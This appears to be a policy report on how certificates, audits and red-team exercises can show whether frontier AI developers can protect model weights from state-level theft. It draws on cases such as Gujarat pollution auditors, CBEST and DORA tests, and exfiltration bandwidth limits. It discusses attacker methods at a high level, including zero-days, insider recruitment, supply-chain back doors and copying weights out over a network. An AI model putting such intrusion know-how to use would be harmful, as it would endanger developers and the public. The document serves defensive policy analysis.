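In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve also allegedly sent its customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. The whistleblower, writing as deepdelver in *Delve*, also said the company hosted web pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place.

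Delve denied the accusations and said that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final reports. IANS treated the case as unproven, so it is weak evidence of how often such fraud happens. But the alleged method would be hard for a customer to detect, because the customer normally sees a finished report, and one based on invented evidence looks much like one based on real evidence.

Honest checkers can also produce misleading documents if their rules lead them to play down problems. NRC inspectors once found a guard at a nuclear plant asleep for more than half an hour. Under the agency's rules, they recorded this as a minor violation because nobody had attacked during that time and guards at the plant hadn't slept on duty more than twice in the past year. The plant kept its public rating of "meeting security objectives". In 2000 and 2001, inspectors recorded 72 minor security violations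 of this kind and no serious ones. The NRC told GAO that the problems were relatively minor and that it had handled them properly.

The plants' own reports were even more reassuring, listing no security problems at any of the 104 reactors in 2001, 2002 or the first half of 2003.

A red team's report can also play down what happened. Testers who reach the server next to the model weights might call this a medium-risk finding because they ran out of time before copying anything. But faking a successful theft is harder than writing a policy, because the testers would need to produce the dummy file, and the developer's logs should show how they got it. A failed attack is much easier to fake, since the testers only have to stop trying.

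### Deciding what to publish

Under the Common Criteria requirements, the PIN pads that shops use to take card payments must resist attempts to add a hidden device that records customers' PINs. The makers of one model, the Ingenico i3300, advertised that it had passed an evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues report that a criminal could cut a small hole in its case, hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs, and hide the recording device in a compartment at the back. Criminals were already using similar attacks.

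When the researchers asked how the device had passed, they couldn't find out which laboratory had tested it or get the report. A licensed laboratory had done the work, but no government body had reviewed it or issued a certificate. The British banks' trade association called such devices "evaluated", which sounds very like "certified". Because nobody outside knew the laboratory's name, its licence was never at risk.

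Banks also cited certificates in disputes with customers who said a thief had used their card, but often refused to show them the evaluation reports. So the customers' experts couldn't check whether the evaluation had covered the attack in question. After a theft of model weights, a developer could use a confidential certificate in the same way.

Developers can select red team results even more easily, because they don't have to disclose that a test took place. Suppose a developer's defences are so weak that an honest red team has an 80 percent chance of breaking in. If the developer hires three teams, one after another, without fixing anything, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one will fail to break in. With ten teams, the chance is 89 percent. The developer can then publish only the clean report, which would mislead the public even though every tester was honest.

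A developer has less control over bounty hunters, who sometimes publish what they find. It can still dispute their account, as Anthropic did when it said Cathedral had broken its rules. Governments have their own reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report on how to break into a nuclear plant or an AI company would help attackers. The public learned how many nuclear plants had failed security tests in the 1990s largely because NRC staff protested.

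### What changed the auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their licences every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. But an audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of the measurements, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

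Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories in two regions. In each region, they randomly assigned half the factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit. Engineers from independent agencies made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these repeat readings.

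Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. According to Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent.

The new system cut false passes by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of audits. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

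The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them and was now more likely to learn how much they polluted. If nobody penalises a developer for a bad report, honest auditors may not have the same effect on its security.

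The researchers introduced all the changes as a package, so they couldn't tell how much each contributed. An AI regulator that copied only the random assignment might get much less benefit. The Gujarat results also cast doubt on rules that only make companies change auditors every few years, because the old system already had such a rule.

Security measurements are harder to repeat than pollution measurements. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. But suppose an honest red team has a 60 percent chance of finding a way to the model weights. If their attempts were independent, two such teams would reach different results 48 percent of the time, even against the same defences. A regulator that cut a team's pay whenever a second team did better would often punish teams for bad luck.

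One way around this comes from an economic theory that Duflo and colleagues cite, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could have a few harmless flaws, such as an old account with too much access, planted in a copy of a developer's network. If an honest team had a 60 percent chance of finding each of five such flaws, independently of the others, it would miss all five only about 1 percent of the time, so a team that found none would need to explain why. The same method would work on an auditor who was supposed to review the accounts.

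There are far fewer frontier AI developers than factories in Gujarat, so a regulator could recheck part of every assessment. No assessor could then hope to be among the 80 percent that nobody rechecks.

### A break-in is harder to buy than a clean report

Suppose half of all developers have weak security. An honest red team breaks into a weak developer 80 percent of the time and a strong one 10 percent of the time, while a lenient team never reports a break-in. If weak and strong developers are equally likely to hire lenient teams, an outsider can conclude the following from one report.

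| Share of red teams that are lenient | Chance that a developer with a clean report is strong | Chance that a developer with a reported break-in is weak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 89% |
| A quarter | 70% | 89% |
| Half | 61% | 89% |
| All | 50% | No reported break-ins |

Lenient testers make clean reports less informative, but a reported break-in means as much as before. If weak developers deliberately look for lenient teams, a clean report becomes evidence of weakness, the same defect that TRUSTe's seal had. In the extreme case, every weak developer hires a lenient team and every strong one hires an honest team. A developer with a clean report then has only a 47 percent chance of being strong, less than the 50 percent an outsider would have assumed without a report.

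The same arithmetic applies to certificates, but certification produces fewer clear failures, partly because vendors can usually fix problems before the final decision. A stolen dummy file is also harder to dismiss than an auditor's finding.

Real break-ins are even harder to ignore. After the activists got into Y-12 in 2012, the guard company replaced at least three managers and one guard lost their job, according to the watchdog group POGO. But the nuclear industry responded to embarrassing mock attacks by campaigning against the exercises.

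A developer that hires its own red team can buy a clean report about as easily as a certificate, and perhaps more easily, since a certifier has to apply a published standard. Attack testing is harder than certification to turn into paperwork when someone else chooses the testers, sets the scope and receives the results directly. The developer should also have to register each test with an outsider before it begins, so that it can't quietly discard the ones it fails.

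## What can either show about a state-level attacker?

When an honest red team fails to reach the weights, that is useful evidence that criminals with similar skills and time would fail too. It is much weaker evidence that a foreign intelligence service would fail, because such a service can use methods that no hired team has.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft for RAND's strongest class of attacker, about 1,000 people who spend years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion. A thousand people working for three years put in 3,000 person-years, which is 2,400 times the 1.25 person-years that five hired testers put in over three months. A state can also do things that a private team of any size could not.

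### What a state adds

A state can collect zero-days and use several against one target. Stuxnet, the sabotage program that the United States and Israel reportedly built to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows. A defender who happened to close one of those holes would still have faced the others.

States also recruit insiders and plant spies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 essay for the American think tank Institute for Progress, reproduces RAND's list of routes into AI systems, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

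A state can also attack through a supplier. Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the American software company SolarWinds in 2019 and hid a back door in an update that about 18,000 customers installed. The back door went unnoticed until December 2020, when the security firm FireEye found it while investigating the theft of its own red team's tools.

A government can also get physical access more easily. Its agents can open a shipment of chips on the way to a data centre, tap a cable, or rent the office next door and record the radio signals that computers give off.

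Patience is the hardest of a state-level attacker's advantages to test. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful unpaid work on XZ Utils, a small compression program found in most Linux systems, before adding a back door in 2024. A Microsoft engineer discovered it by chance after noticing that logins took half a second too long. Nobody has publicly proved who Jia Tan was, though many experts suspect a state.

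AI has narrowed one of these gaps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who tried to use Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop summarised the report as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. In one case, Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for producing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. But Anthropic mostly sees attackers who use its own models, and the best state teams may avoid them. Access to Claude also doesn't give undergraduates a state's ability to place someone inside a chip maker.

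### What a hired red team can't imitate

A developer can't authorise attacks on anyone else's systems, so its red team can't lawfully break into a chip maker or tap an engineer's home internet connection. Blackmailing the engineer would be illegal under any contract. Testers could pose as foreign spies and offer staff $1 million, which might reveal who is open to bribery, but few companies would want to do that to their employees.

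Other methods are legal but expensive. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys zero-days, offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. Flaws in less popular software cost less, but a red team might be able to use one in only a single exercise, because the defenders could record the attack and report the flaw to the software's maker.

Imitating a patient attacker might be affordable. Paying a tester $500,000 a year to work undercover at a developer for two years would cost $1 million, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. However, the developer would learn only how it handled one fake employee.

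An assumed-breach exercise can avoid some of these limits by starting testers with an administrator's account, or with control of a server as though they had used a zero-day. But somebody has to guess where a state would get in. If nobody imagines a flaw in the system that approves access to the weights, the testers will never start from there. The exercise also doesn't measure how hard it would have been to gain that initial access.

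A weak attacker can still disprove a claim of strong security. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with help from Claude. If OpenAI had claimed that the systems they reached could withstand a state, the break-in would have disproved that claim. It would not have disproved a claim about the model weights unless the researchers had reached the weights too.

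The same reasoning applies to an incident at Anthropic's suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but they took no weights. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes. A spy with the same key would have tried harder to avoid being noticed and reported.

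### Scoring a state operation

Common Criteria evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points. An attack that scores 20 to 24 points requires an attacker in the scheme's top band, High. An attack that scores 25 or more is "beyond High", and even the strictest evaluation doesn't require a product to resist it.

The last three columns are estimates. The lone expert studies a product bought in a shop, while the other two attack a developer.

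| Factor | Range of points | Three-month red team | Lone expert, seven months | State operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and use the flaw | 0 (a day) to 19 (over six months) | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) to 11 (known to very few people) | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Access to the target | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (over a month, hard to get) | 4 | 0 | 10 |
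| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built kinds) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 0 to 57 | 23 | 25 | 57 |

Time and expertise alone give the state operation 27 points, which is over the limit. The strictest certificate therefore gives some assurance that a state couldn't get in with little effort, but under the scheme's own rules it gives none against a high-effort operation.

The scale also can't distinguish a state from a patient individual. The lone expert in the table scores 25, just beyond High. Roche spent about two years on EUCLEAK, with a long break. Evaluators score smart cards with a separate version of the table, however. Points for time stop rising after six months, so a seven-month operation earns the same points for time as a seven-year one.

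A more serious problem is that the score includes the work of finding a flaw as well as using it. A state may have already found the flaw for another operation and stolen the design documents. An attack that evaluators would rate beyond High could then take that state only an afternoon.

A certifier could add higher bands for states, but its laboratories would still have no way to carry out the attacks.

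### Attacks by the state's own agencies

Nevo, who led the RAND study that defined the Security Levels, proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. They would use zero-days, physical break-ins and deception, and would also start from insiders' credentials to test the defences against a rogue employee. Nevo argues that commercial penetration testers cannot replicate some of these techniques. Developers would have to fix critical findings quickly.

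If five developers each faced an exercise every quarter, with 100 people on each, the agencies would need about 500 people full time. Cyber Command has around 6,000 in its main operational force, all with other work to do. Each exercise would have as many people as RAND's OC4 class of attacker, but only a tenth as many as the SL5 threat model. AI agents could take over some of the work, since the UK's AI Security Institute has already seen them break into a simulated company network unaided.

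A quarterly schedule also makes it hard for the agencies to imitate a patient attacker. They could address this by running operations that span several exercises, for instance by placing an undercover employee in one quarter and using that person two years later.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because agencies keep some zero-days for spying, and a zero-day loses most of its value once the software's maker learns of it. During an exercise, the developer's defenders would record everything, and a foreign service that had already broken in could watch too and copy the American tools. The NSA has lost control of its tools before. It kept a Windows flaw secret for years, but in 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the agency's tool for exploiting it, and North Korean hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack.

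The agencies would therefore be tempted to hold back their best methods, which would make the developer look safer than it is. Or they might use those methods and refuse to explain how they got in, which would make the weaknesses hard to fix. They could partly avoid this choice by using zero-days they have already decided to report to the vendors.

Developers also have reasons to distrust the testers. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA and its British counterpart had copied data travelling between Google's data centres. Google holds users' conversations that an intelligence agency might like to read, and it would now have to invite the NSA in. The NSA and Cyber Command are also part of the Pentagon, which buys AI from some developers and barred Anthropic from federal systems in 2026 after a dispute over military uses. Anthropic might fear an unfair report, and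 other developers might fear that the Pentagon would be lenient with its favourite supplier.

Some of the necessary knowledge is moving to the developers anyway. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Former spies can help a private red team anticipate how a state would attack, but they can't lawfully bring classified tools. Each specialist a developer hires also leaves the agencies with one fewer.

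Developers outside the United States would need other arrangements. A French company such as Mistral would be unlikely to let the NSA attack it, and a Chinese one certainly wouldn't. British or French agencies could test companies in their own countries, but with different tools and perhaps different standards, so the results would be hard to compare. Governments would probably also classify the details, so a European bank would have to trust the US government's statement that an American developer had done well.

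No agency seems to have announced an exercise of this kind by early December 2026, though one could have happened in secret. The closest American laws don't require one. Section 1513 calls for standards, and Section 6601 has the NSA write guidance.

Even with these problems, such exercises could find weaknesses that nobody else would look for. They would probably improve a developer's security more than outsiders' confidence in it.

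### Limits that an inspector can check

Some defences don't depend on how skilled the attacker is. If the only cable out of a building can carry one megabit per second, even a state-level attacker would need about 185 days to copy two terabytes of model weights through it. An inspector can check the cable's limit directly. A red team would be a poor way to check it, because the testers would have to spend the full 185 days copying the weights to show how long it takes.

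The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection, which gives the following times for two terabytes of weights. A thief could cut the file to half a terabyte by storing each number less precisely, with 4 bits instead of 16, which would usually make the model only slightly worse.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 0.5 terabytes | Text that could leave per second |
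|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 20 million words |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 20,000 words |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 15 months | 2,000 words |
| 10 kilobits per second | 51 years | 13 years | 200 words |

With a limit of one megabit per second, an attacker as patient as Jia Tan could copy the full file almost four times in two years if nobody noticed. To make copying even the smaller file take five years, the developer would need a limit of about 25 kilobits, or some 500 words, per second. That might be enough for a small research group's questions and answers, but not for a service with millions of customers.

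In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose best model would be worth more used inside the company than sold. They would keep that model on a network with no outside connections. A model that the public uses from ordinary data centres, as in today's business, couldn't have the same protection.

Anthropic already limits outgoing data with network-level restrictions. According to its first Risk Report, in February 2026, these make copying the weights slower and easier to detect. An inspector should give more credit to a physical limit, because an intruder can't change it from a keyboard.

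A state would attack the assumptions behind the limit. It could bribe the people who carry encrypted drives out of the building, or plant an engineer at the company that makes the limiting device. It could also send malicious data in instead of taking data out. Stuxnet got into the isolated control network at Natanz, probably on a USB stick, and did its damage without having to send anything back. The SL5 draft calls for screening incoming data, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that current methods of detecting malicious content are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

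Another assumption is that encryption will hold. The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between sites, so that a spy inside one supplier can't expose the traffic alone. Thiergart and colleagues still list as an open question whether such links can withstand attacks by states. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. If both devices rely on the same mathematics, one discovery could defeat them together.

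The inspector would also have to visit every place that holds a copy of the model's weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so inspecting only Anthropic's offices would miss most of the risk from spies at those companies.

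Inspection can strongly support a narrow claim, such as how long it would take to copy the weights through a particular cable if the attacker controlled every computer inside the facility. A red team's failure to steal the weights could never support that claim against a state. But the claim covers only that cable, and a state could still take the weights out by a route the inspector missed.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

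On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Faisal reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) also attributes the ratings to those two people, so the wider press coverage adds no evidence.

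Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' security, agreed with the ratings. Rosen told the newspaper that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what a developer needs against China. Rosen is at least a named expert, but the remark includes no list of missing measures that an outsider could check.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about the exact level, since a reviewer who can't see the access logs or the network can hardly confirm that a developer meets every part of SL3. But showing that a developer falls short of SL4 takes much less evidence, because one missing essential measure is enough and the developer may admit to it.

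Anthropic's February Risk Report lists the attackers that ASL-3, the security standard for its more capable models, is not meant to stop.

- State programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new combinations of flaws or by turning an insider.
- About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing.
- Sophisticated insiders, which it defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access.

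RAND meant SL3 to stop both criminal syndicates and insiders with real access. Anthropic's stated aim covers the syndicates but excludes the employees best placed to take the weights. The company's own description would therefore lead one to expect the disputed rating of just below SL3, even if RAND never saw the inside of Anthropic's network.

Anthropic also wrote that it had broadly aligned its programme with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, so a developer can follow both of these common security schemes while stating that it does not defend against state-level attackers.

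Anthropic's position had changed little by August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second report, says that state attackers with new zero-day attacks remained out of scope. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar of protecting against them. It can judge its own security well, but it can't know as much about its rivals', and the comparison makes its own weakness look normal.

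Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. Its models are moving into more data centres, and some operators protect the models better than others. Attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. As the company makes it harder to misuse its paid service or train a copy of a model on its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The two reports list the same ten main controls, with small differences in wording. In February only one control, the rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights, carried a note that Anthropic had removed some details for safety. In August, according to the blogger, Anthropic had removed caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had found more weaknesses or had only become more careful about describing them.

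Nobody outside the company seems to have checked these pages for the public. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request an external review of the report but has not done so. The pages are still fairly convincing evidence on the main point, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its vulnerability to state attackers.

OpenAI has published less that can be compared. In 2025 Nevo found that OpenAI's safety framework did not commit the company to any concrete security benchmark, even for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism more likely. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Both companies may have raised their security targets since then. The reported reviews gave no rating for Google.

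The developers know roughly what a higher level of security would take. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures would slow down their work, so a developer that adopted them alone could fall behind. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, therefore wants the government to require more.

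### Can any developer be proof against a state?

Some security specialists think no company could protect a file it uses every day from a government that had made stealing it a top priority. They doubt that even RAND's strictest measures would be enough. They also expect companies to adopt weaker versions and call them equivalent, because real isolation would make normal business almost impossible. On this view, developers should put more effort into limiting the harm after a theft.

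The supporters of SL5 don't promise complete protection either, as RAND's cautious wording shows. If SL5 gave a developer an 85 percent chance of holding out against one state for two years, the chance of holding out against three states attacking independently would be about 61 percent.

Partial protection can still help a lot by delaying the theft. If better training methods keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, after two years a rival could train an equally good model with an eighth as much. Stealing the old weights would then save that rival much less than at the start. Delay helps less against terrorists who might use the model to make a weapon, since an old model can be just as dangerous unless other defences have improved in the meantime.

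Neither certifiers nor red teams should call any developer "state-proof". A certifier could not promise that China would fail to steal the weights, but could honestly state that a thief who controlled every computer in the building would still need at least 15 months to copy them over the network, provided the inspectors had found every cable.

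## How have other sectors combined certificates with attacks?

Other sectors combine written requirements with attacks, in very different proportions. European financial regulators make large banks pay red teams to attack them. France and Germany certify security products after testers have attacked them for a fixed number of days. The US government is automating its checks on cloud services. The Pentagon has changed how it inspects its networks, and separate red teams attack them.

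### CBEST: attacks that a regulator supervises

In CBEST, which the Bank of England started in 2014, a bank, insurer or other financial company hires a red team to attack its live systems while its regulators supervise. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can ask for a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a company can also volunteer. Regulators regularly agree a list of companies to test, so a company can't count on being tested at fixed intervals.

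| Phase | Usual length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 6 weeks | The regulator names the services that matter most, and the company proposes the systems to attack and hires accredited firms |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | A firm studies who might attack the company and how, and writes realistic scenarios |
| Penetration testing | 14 weeks | Testers plan the attack, carry out the scenarios and assess the defenders |
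| Closure | 4 weeks | The company agrees a repair plan with the regulator |

These phases add up to 34 weeks, but the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* puts the average at 9 to 12 months. Hiring the testers can take a long time.

The company pays the testers, which gives them a reason to please it. To limit this, CBEST requires the regulator to agree the scope, which makes it harder for a company to leave out its weakest systems. The testers must also tell the regulator if they suspect that the company has excluded vulnerable systems, warned its defenders, altered the reports or pressed for a good result. But a testing firm that reports its client probably won't get hired again, so this duty may not work well without other pressure. Regulators now strongly encourage companies to change testers between assessments and will question those that don't.

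The guide states that a CBEST is "not a pass/fail test". The company and the regulator agree on repairs, and the regulator then tracks them for six to 12 months or longer. The testers also give an opinion on how much further they could have got with more time and resources. This opinion is untested, but it is useful because real attackers may have more of both.

Until 2023, the regulators shared CBEST results only with the companies that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish an anonymized summary. The latest, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), covers 13 assessments in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per company.

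Many of the weaknesses were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Some helpdesks did little to check who was calling. Some companies hadn't separated the systems where they develop software from the ones their customers use. The testers were often imitating highly capable state attackers, but they didn't need a state's special tools to exploit these weaknesses. The findings are therefore weak evidence of how these companies would cope with an attacker who had those tools.

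The summary also includes the companies' scores for their own threat intelligence, meaning how well they collect and use information about attackers. On average, these scores were above target in every area. They don't contradict the testers' findings, because they don't measure defences, but a reader who saw only the scores would get a much more favourable impression of the companies' security.

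It is hard to tell whether CBEST has made companies safer. The regulators wrote that their findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses" (quoted in American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*). The companies in the sample change from year to year, so the continuing gaps don't show that testing fails. To measure the effect, the regulators would need to publish how the same companies did in successive tests, and how often testers reached their final targets.

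### TIBER-EU and DORA: a certificate that an attack took place

In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for similar tests that EU countries could choose to adopt. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, made such tests compulsory for the most important financial companies. These companies must run one on their live systems at least every three years, although the authorities can change the interval.

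The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). They cover systemically important banks, the largest insurers, clearing houses, major stock exchanges, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. Authorities can exempt a company if they judge that the risk doesn't justify a test.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Company sends its initial plan | Within 3 months of notice |
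| Company submits the scope for approval | Within 6 months of notice |
| Threat intelligence | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Testers' report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Defenders' report and joint replay | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Summary of findings and repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that the reports are complete |

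The testers follow at least three scenarios. If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", as in an assumed breach. The authority assigns at least two people to each test and follows it throughout. The Commission encourages authorities not to let those people supervise the bank during the test, since a bank will probably be more open with someone who isn't also judging its overall health.

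Twelve weeks is long for a commercial attack, but a bank that does the minimum is attacked for only about 8 percent of each three-year cycle. Even if every test found every flaw, a flaw that appeared at a random moment would stay open for 18 months on average before the next test.

At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. It lists the dates, the length of the attack, the functions in scope, any that went untested, and the documents the authority examined. It doesn't have to include whether the testers reached their targets, so a bank whose testers reached all of them can receive much the same attestation as one whose testers reached none.

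This makes the attestation nearly useless to a customer who wants to know how secure the bank is. Its purpose is to let authorities in other EU countries accept the test instead of demanding their own. The attestation gives the bank a reason to keep the test secret, because the bank can lose it by breaching that secrecy. The bank also has less reason to seek lenient testers, because it doesn't need them to get the attestation. It may still prefer a mild report, because its supervisors read the findings and expect repairs.

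Banks can use their own staff as testers for two out of three tests, but the largest banks must always hire outsiders. The people who gather threat intelligence must not defend the bank at the same time, which rules out one of the conflicts of interest in the American nuclear exercises.

The bank pays for all this. BAUER GROUP's compliance guide, *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, gives a typical budget of €150,000 to €500,000 and a deadline of January 2028 for the first tests. The company doesn't have to undergo such tests itself, so its budget figure is only a rough indication. Few banks have probably completed a test under the new rules, and it is too early to judge the rules' effect.

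DORA could reach AI developers indirectly. A bank has to identify the suppliers behind its critical functions and, if they are in scope, make sure they take part in the test. A bank that ran its fraud checks on OpenAI's models might have to include OpenAI in the test. But the testers would be trying to disrupt or corrupt the bank's fraud checks, and might never target the model weights.

### CSPN and BSZ: certificates after a fixed number of days

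France introduced the CSPN, or first-level security certification, in 2008 as a cheaper and faster alternative to Common Criteria. The maker of a product such as a firewall or an encryption program hires a laboratory licensed by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The laboratory normally gets 25 person-days, or 35 if the product includes cryptography, usually spread over about two months. Its evaluators install the product, check that it does what the maker claims, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. ANSSI reads their report and decides whether to issue a certificate.

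Germany's BSI followed in 2021 with the BSZ, or accelerated security certification. It also sets the evaluators' time in advance, according to the product, and requires the maker to fix flaws found while the certificate is valid, which is normally two years. This partly solves the problem Infineon's customers had with EUCLEAK, when the patched version had no certificate. In 2022 the two agencies agreed to recognise each other's certificates.

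Neither scheme is generally compulsory, although French public bodies often look for products that ANSSI has approved. A CSPN evaluation costs tens of thousands of euros, far less than most Common Criteria evaluations. If a product fails, its maker can fix it and apply again. The agencies list the products that pass but apparently don't publish how many fail, so outsiders can't easily tell how strict the tests are.

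The fixed time makes a certificate's meaning unusually clear. It means roughly that competent evaluators had 25 days and found no serious way in. The agency also reads every laboratory's report, so a maker can't hide earlier failures from it, whereas a developer could hide a hired red team's bad reports.

A short evaluation mostly catches flaws that are quick to find. Suppose a flaw takes evaluators 10 days to find on average, and they have the same chance of finding it each day. They would have a 92 percent chance of finding it within 25 days. If it takes 500 days on average, the chance falls to 5 percent. On RAND's scale, 25 person-days is closest to the effort of the professional hacker that SL2 should stop. The evaluators also spend some of their days reading manuals and setting up the product.

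AI makes a limit in days harder to interpret, because two certificates with the same limit may no longer represent the same effort. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the AI Security Institute's simulated network took less than six hours, so a laboratory with several AI agents could now attempt much more in 25 days than one without them.

### FedRAMP 20x: checking cloud services by machine

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, began in 2011. A company that wanted to sell to federal agencies traditionally had to write long documents explaining how its service met the security controls in NIST's catalogue. An independent assessor checked them and ran a yearly penetration test.

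A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the written documentation with Key Security Indicators, such as whether people log in with a method that resists phishing. The company writes software that checks its systems against each indicator, and it shares the results in machine-readable form. An assessor can then examine how each check works and its results over time, instead of relying on a description written months earlier.

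Software can collect evidence every hour, but the evidence helps only if someone is available to act on it. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes the first pilot, held in summer 2025 for services that handle less sensitive data. FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions but reviewed only 13, partly because it hadn't expected so many. Then a government shutdown kept its staff from meeting companies for about six weeks. All the later phases slipped by about three months, according to FedRAMP's *The Work Continues* (2025).

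FedRAMP (2026) reports that a second pilot, for services with moderately sensitive data, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. By late 2026 the scheme had moved past the pilots. FedRAMP planned to accept ordinary applications from the quarter beginning in July 2026, and *FedRAMP News 2026* (2026), by Knox Systems, which sells FedRAMP services, describes the route as open.

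| Class | Former name | 20x route in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pilot | Part of the initial launch |
| B | Low | Part of the initial launch |
| C | Moderate | Part of the initial launch |
| D | High | Pilot scheduled for October 2026 to March 2027 |

A developer that wanted FedRAMP High, which RAND's SL4 calls for, would therefore still have to use the older route or join the pilot. Between April and September 2027, FedRAMP plans to stop accepting new applications through the older route from services built for the cloud. Companies already certified through that route will have to convert their documents to a machine-readable format by 30 September 2027 or lose their certification, according to GovDataHosting's *FedRAMP 20x and New Certification Classes* (2026).

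The cost of FedRAMP 20x is hard to estimate this early. Some of the spending shifts from consultants who write documents to engineers who build security checks. Knox Systems reports that FedRAMP found companies would need to involve their engineers heavily.

FedRAMP also found that companies in the first pilot took very different approaches. This weakens one of certification's main advantages, since buyers can't easily compare two companies if one checks every account each day and the other checks a sample each month.

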